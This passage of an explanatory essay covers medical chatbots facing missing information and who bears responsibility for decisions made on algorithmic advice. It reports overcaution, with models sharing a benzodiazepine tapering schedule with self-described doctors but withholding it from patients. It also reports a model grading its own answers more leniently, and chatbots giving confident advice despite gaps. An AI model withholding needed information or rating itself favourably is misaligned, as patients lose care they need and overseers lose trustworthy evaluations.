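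Each case came with and without objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Among patients who could safely stay at home, the chatbot recommended unnecessary care in 34 percent of responses with the data and 95 percent without. For diabetic ketoacidosis, however, it underestimated the urgency in 5 of 16 responses with the data and in none without. In those five, it often described some of the results as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the chatbot is unlikely to do better with the incomplete information that real users provide. It did do better with less information on diabetic ketoacidosis, although the cases without the data still included the symptoms.

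Extra data also affected a safety feature, a banner offering crisis support. In one scenario, a user described suicidal thoughts and a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no objective data, and in none when such data was included.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading because it did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that patients can answer follow-up questions and add context. The test ruled this out because each prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now, even if it would normally ask a question first.

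In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered. They gave the original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. The table covers the four case descriptions behind the 52 percent figure, two for each illness.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-rated |
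|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The free-text answers were less alarming than the 50 percent figure suggests. When the diabetic patient gave no measurements, the models typically said the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The AI graders scored only the main recommendation, so they counted most of these answers as under-rated. A patient who followed the whole answer would be fairly safe, but one who read only "see a doctor today" might wait too long.

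The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency. But the replication does not show that the advice is safe, because nobody sent the model a second message. Across all 60 cases, 60 percent of free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37 percent included a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted replies that answer the model's questions before anyone scores its advice.

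Recent chatbots recognise most emergencies when they have all the facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-rated 5.5 percent of psychiatric emergencies, and that 97 percent of their errors across all levels of urgency were too cautious. But each message contained every relevant fact, and half were longer than 564 words. Few people in a crisis would write that much, and someone with mania or paranoia may not realise that their thoughts are symptoms. The chatbots also expressed high confidence all 23 times they under-rated an emergency, so their confidence would not have warned the user.

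### Removing details from complete questions

Researchers can measure the effect of an omission by deleting facts from a question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this with two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed one category of information at a time, such as the patient's age and sex, symptom history, physical examination findings or test results.

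Removing any category of information reduced accuracy overall. In the larger set, examination findings and test results mattered most, and demographic details were among the least important. In the harder set, the history of the symptoms mattered most, followed by demographic details. Commercial models such as GPT-4o were more accurate than small open models but lost more accuracy when key details were missing.

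Examination findings and test results are also the information that users at home are least able to provide. A chatbot can ask how a pain began but cannot press on the user's abdomen. Some missing facts can only be obtained through an examination or a test.

Exam questions probably understate the effect of missing facts on real conversations in one respect. An exam question's list of possible answers gives the model a hint about what the missing facts might have been, whereas a user who types a few symptoms provides no such list.

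### Whether models notice what is missing

Having doctors grade a chatbot's answers is not enough to reveal what the user left out. In Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, physicians judged 76 percent of 212 answers from earlier models to be valid. But a physician who reads only the question and answer cannot know about a symptom that the user never typed. Several benchmarks address this by controlling which facts are missing:

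- MediQ simulates a patient who starts with partial information and reveals further facts when the model asks. The model decides when it knows enough to answer, and its score depends on the final answer.
- QuestBench uses logic, planning and mathematics problems that each lack one necessary fact. The model has to choose the question that would supply it.
- AbstentionBench includes questions that have no good answer, for example because they are too vague or rest on a false premise, and checks whether the model declines to answer.
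- HealthBench grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria set by 262 physicians, as *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) describes. Some criteria reward a model for seeking information it needs.

These tests measure different skills. A model can recognise that it lacks information but ask the wrong question, or decline to answer when one good question would have been enough.

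The strongest models of 2026 do well when a test explicitly gives them the option to ask questions. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models triage patient-safety reports and includes 1,362 cases with missing facts. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked roughly one question per case. Several other models often asked nothing, and models specialised for medicine almost never asked. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, asked at least four questions in most cases but rarely identified the missing fact.

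Open conversation is harder because nothing tells the model that it can ask questions. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good reply would point out the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. The table shows how often AI judges found that models gave a confident answer instead.

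| Model | Confident answers, judged by GPT-5.5 | Confident answers, judged by models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 scored much higher when it judged its own answers. Clinicians were stricter than most of the AI judges. In a sample of 50 replies, two independent clinicians rated 52 and 70 percent as appropriate, while the AI judges rated 66 to 84 percent as appropriate.

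The deletions were crude, and of the 33 shortened messages behind that sample, 14 could still be answered and 24 broke off mid-word. The models may miss ordinary omissions more often than they missed these deletions, because a user who forgets to mention a symptom leaves no broken word to show that something is missing.

The same models answered 92 to 96 percent of ordinary medical exam questions correctly. When Afrasyab removed the case description and added the option "not enough information", the models still chose a specific answer 10 to 20 percent of the time. Lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

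### One unasked question about a headache

The harm from a missing fact depends on what the chatbot does about it. Suppose 100,000 people tell a chatbot only that they have a terrible headache, and 200 of them have a bleed around the brain. The headache began suddenly in 90 percent of those with a bleed and 10 percent of the others. If a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, a trip is worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is above about 0.5 percent.

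Without the answer to "Did it begin suddenly?", the chance is 0.2 percent, and the right advice is to rest. If the answer is yes, the chance becomes

180 / (180 + 9,980) ≈ 1.8%

and the right advice is to go to hospital. If the answer is no, the chance falls to about 0.02 percent. Real triage would use other facts too, but here this one question decides the advice.

The table compares several responses by total harm, measured in unnecessary trips. The rates at which users overlook advice or leave the chat are invented, and anyone who leaves is assumed to stay at home.

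| What the chatbot does | Bleeds missed | Unnecessary trips | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises rest | 200 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Sends everyone to hospital | 0 | 99,800 | 99,800 |
| Advises rest "assuming it came on gradually"; half of those with a sudden headache correct it | 110 | 4,990 | 27,000 |
| Advises hospital if the headache was sudden and rest if not; a quarter overlook the condition | 65 | 7,485 | 20,500 |
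| Asks how it began; 5% leave without answering | 29 | 9,481 | 15,300 |
| Asks ten questions, including this one; 5% leave at each | 92 | 5,975 | 24,400 |

In this example, asking one good question works best. It works better than conditional advice as long as fewer users leave without answering than would overlook the condition. Asking ten questions loses much of the benefit because about 40 percent of users leave before the end. The other nine questions might reveal other illnesses, but this example does not include that benefit.

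A chatbot can reduce the harm from a long questionnaire by giving the conditional warning first. If three-quarters of the people who leave early have understood the warning, the total harm with ten questions falls from 24,400 to about 16,600. Asking the most decisive question first would help for the same reason.

Google researchers tested a related design in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary chatbot and with one trained to ask for details, which displayed its best current answer beside its questions. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the second chatbot and 3.3 with the ordinary one. People found the second chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference between the two for ease of use or for future questions. The study did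 not measure whether the advice was correct. Participants also had to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot, so the results are weak evidence of how many people would give up at home.

Where the questions appear matters too. In an earlier version, the chatbot placed its questions within long answers, and only 1 of 10 people answered any directly. Some did not notice the questions or thought they were rhetorical. Just instructing a model to ask more questions may not work, since Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which this made performance worse.

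Referring the user to a person is the safest response when the missing fact requires an examination, but doing so as a general policy causes unnecessary trips. In the headache example, sending everyone to hospital would be better than asking one question only if a missed bleed were more than about 3,100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Excessive caution can also withhold information that a patient needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found that models shared more with users who presented themselves as doctors than with patients asking about the same case. One model gave a schedule for gradually stopping a benzodiazepine, a sedative, to a doctor but not to a patient. Without the schedule, a patient who cannot see a doctor may stop the drug abruptly, which can be dangerous.

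Access to medical records can give a chatbot some of the information it would otherwise have to ask for. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes a feature that lets users share their records with the chatbot. A record can show that someone has diabetes, but not how today's headache began. The missing crisis banner in the ChatGPT Health test also suggests that more data can sometimes make a chatbot less responsive to what the user has just said.

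Doctors quoted in AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* (2026) recommend giving a chatbot as many details as possible, and not using one for symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache. This advice is sensible for symptoms that people know are alarming, but it would help the diabetic patient in the ChatGPT Health test less, because that emergency began with thirst, frequent urination and mild nausea.

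## Who answers for a decision made on non-binding advice

A person who asks a chatbot about their own headache bears the consequences of following or ignoring its advice. Doctors, judges and loan officers make decisions that affect other people, and may later have to justify a bad result to an employer or a court. If the blame they face depends on whether they followed the advice, the advice can change their decisions even when it contains no new information.

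### Blame for going against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this with a judge who must detain or release a defendant. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble does harm a, and releasing someone who then offends does harm b. They add an extra personal cost, x, which the judge bears after releasing someone against a recommendation to detain if that person then offends. After such a recommendation, the judge detains when

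risk of an offence > a / (a + b + x)

The risk is the judge's own estimate after taking the advice into account. If a is 1 and b is 4, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. The table shows how different kinds of blame move that threshold when the advice is to detain.

| Blame, beyond the harm itself | Threshold for detaining | Risk of 15% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
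| None | 20% | Release | Detain |
| 5 units for an offence after release against advice | 10% | Detain (wrong) | Detain |
| 1 unit for needless detention on advice | 33% | Release | Release (wrong) |
| Both errors cost twice as much, whatever the advice | 20% | Release | Detain |

The situation in the second row can make advice worse than none. Suppose the judge puts the risk of offending at 15 percent for each of 300 defendants, and the algorithm recommends detaining them all without adding any information. If the judge releases them, 45 offend, which causes 180 units of harm. Detaining them causes 255 units, one for each defendant who would not have offended. Without the algorithm, the judge would have released them.

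McLaughlin and Spiess give reasons to expect this kind of blame. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and rejecting a recommendation invites questions. They also expect people to be blamed less for being too cautious, because nobody finds out that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble, and an unnecessary medical test seldom leads to a lawsuit.

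This adds to the harm from alert thresholds that designers set low because they fear blame for misses. An operator could filter out many of the resulting false alarms, but one who also fears blame will act on more of them. The size of this effect must vary between workplaces, and the model does not measure it. For example, prescribers who override most drug alerts evidently do not fear much blame for doing so.

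In the third row, the reverse case, an organisation punishes people for deferring to a machine that turns out to be wrong, so the judge rejects some good advice. The last row shows that accountability can be strict without distorting decisions, as long as the penalty is proportional to the harm and does not depend on whether the person agreed with the advice.

An organisation that cannot change how it assigns blame can still change the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making fewer of the recommendations that people fear to reject, and withholding advice when the algorithm is unsure, much as COMPOSER labels some sepsis cases indeterminate. They prove that a well-chosen system with the option to withhold advice leads to decisions at least as good as those of the person or the algorithm alone. The proof assumes that nobody faces extra blame for an error made when advice was withheld.

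### Formal and real authority

A judge who is too afraid to reject a recommendation still has the legal power to reject it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their account, real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows little about a project will often approve a subordinate's proposal, and an overloaded manager has less time to learn enough to object.

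The same can happen between an operator and an advisor. If the operator always follows the advice, the advice is in effect the decision. But frequent agreement does not prove that the operator is following the advice, because the operator might have reached the same answers alone. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 loan applicants with a low credit score. The score accounts for only about 3 of those refusals if staff would have refused 95 applicants without seeing it, but about 68 if they would have refused 30.

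### When a credit score counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a credit score was only advice. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

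Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people. It applies when there is a decision, based solely on automated processing, that has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Under SCHUFA's argument, its scores would have fallen outside the rule because a bank made the final choice.

The CJEU held that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not have to explain its score because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it.

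Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or national or EU law authorises it with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court required the same minimum protection where a law authorises the scoring. The referring court seriously doubted whether German law validly authorised it.

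The ruling is based on actual rather than formal authority, but its reach depends on what lenders do. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another. The phrase "almost all cases" describes how often the banks' decisions agreed with the score, so it does not show how many applicants they would have refused anyway. A stricter causal test would be more accurate but much harder for a rejected applicant to meet.

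### Advice that a doctor can check

American medical regulation draws the line mainly by how a product is designed and what it is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its guidance on that exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January 2026, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

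- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

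For the last condition, the FDA recommends describing the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies in plain language. It also recommends that the software show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted inputs. The FDA does not exempt software for critical, urgent decisions from regulation because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice, and it cites automation bias as another reason. A tool that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours is therefore regulated, even though a tool that predicts a patient's general risk of future heart trouble can be exempt.

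The 2026 guidance allows more room for software that offers a single recommendation. Offering only one would normally count as directing the professional, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington nevertheless concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision, first issued on 6 January, is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The guidance is not binding, though the four conditions are in the law.

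A doctor who can review a recommendation may not do so, or may review it poorly. In the dermatology study, cited passages seemed to make some wrong answers more persuasive. Software could meet all four conditions and still have real authority in a busy clinic, because the test does not depend on how often doctors follow the software's advice.

The exemption also gives developers a reason to limit both authority and sensing. In Innolitics' transcript, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but continuous glucose readings count as a pattern. A company that wants to avoid device regulation might therefore leave out the continuous readings, even if they would reveal more hazards. The distinction has some justification, because a doctor can check a single number more easily than software's interpretation of a long trace, but a system that escapes review because it has fewer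 inputs is not necessarily safer.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that advises patients or caregivers can count as a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many that only make recommendations. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the rule on human oversight, requires makers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Makers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as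 policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which according to the National Law Review includes credit assessment, employment and education. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The GDPR already applies, so lenders and credit agencies must comply with the SCHUFA ruling now.

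Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 should not put the duty to address automation bias on the system's maker alone. The maker controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and time pressure, which also cause the bias. Another article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. They think courts could read the two articles together and extend the duty to the organisation that uses the system.

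Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, as the flight-simulator experiments showed for errors of omission. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that makers may just add a notice about the bias, and argue that the law should require measures that work.

Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. One approved mistake does not prove automation bias, and people may not agree on the right answer. Suppose a recruitment system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interview, and its maker treats a selection rate for women below 80 percent of the rate for men as a sign of unfairness. Here it is 75 percent, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who approves the list could be deferring to the system or making a reasonable judgement about a small sample.

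Makers might also respond by encouraging overseers to reject too much advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may deliberately prefer human errors to errors that give machines more power. Rejecting good advice would harm the organisation and the people the advice would have helped.

### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

A right to override can make the operator responsible for failures that they had little chance of preventing. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

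One of her examples is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but they were acting on misleading readings. Managers had also left a recurring filter problem unresolved, and workers had accidentally left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The President's Commission also described systemic problems, but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures.

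The pattern could recur at LaGuardia. The controller cleared the fire truck to cross the runway, but the airport's owner had decided not to fit the transponders that the tower's alarm needed.

Misplaced blame also weakens the maker's incentive to repair the system. Suppose a flaw will cause ten accidents that cost $200,000 each, and a $1 million repair would prevent them. The repair is worth making because it avoids $2 million in losses. But if operators and their employers pay 80 percent of the accident costs, the repair saves the maker only $400,000, so the maker has no financial reason to do it.

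The newspaper headlines Elish cites show how the public heard about an accident, but not how courts or employers divided responsibility. Operators with limited control can still be at fault for what they did control, and her concept alone does not settle how much blame they deserve. The sensible response to her criticism is to hold each party responsible in proportion to its control, which would leave the operator partly responsible.

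### When people cannot do the overseeing

Many policies allow a government to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, he argued, the promise of oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable, and the overseer takes the blame when it fails.

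Green would put the main burden on institutions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises the proposal as requiring an agency to justify and evaluate its use of an algorithm, then submit it to democratic review and approval. Much of the checking would then happen before anyone has been harmed, when reviewers have time to test the system on many cases.

Green's objection applies better to errors that people and systems share than to data faults like those in Pennsylvania, which child-welfare staff partly corrected. Institutional reviewers also cannot anticipate every patient or family. They could establish that a formula works well on average and still not know that one person has just broken a leg.

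Before relying on human overseers, an agency could test them by adding errors to practice cases. If the overseers caught only 5 of 50 errors, the agency would have good reason not to count their approval as a safeguard.

### Keeping a responsible person

Both criticisms are strongest when the overseer is there only to approve the output. A good case remains for a responsible person who has relevant information, enough time and the practical power to change the outcome. Unlike a fixed score, such a person can act on facts the system lacks, hear an objection from someone like OQ, correct a mistaken record and give reasons for the result.

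Responsibility for a decision can lie with people other than the operator. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot answer for an automatic recovery, so those who designed, tested and approved the system must. Likewise, if a hospital lets software block prescriptions, whoever judged that the block would do more good than harm should answer for that judgement. A doctor remains responsible for using what they learned at the bedside, but not for a gap in the software's inputs that it never disclosed.

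How the organisation reviews decisions matters as much as whom it names as responsible. If it investigates only overrides that end badly, it creates the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and staff learn that following advice is safer for them. It could instead review a random sample of accepted and rejected advice, and hide the outcomes from reviewers until they have judged each decision on what the operator knew at the time. A doctor who rejected a recommendation for a good reason would then be at no greater risk of blame than one who followed it.
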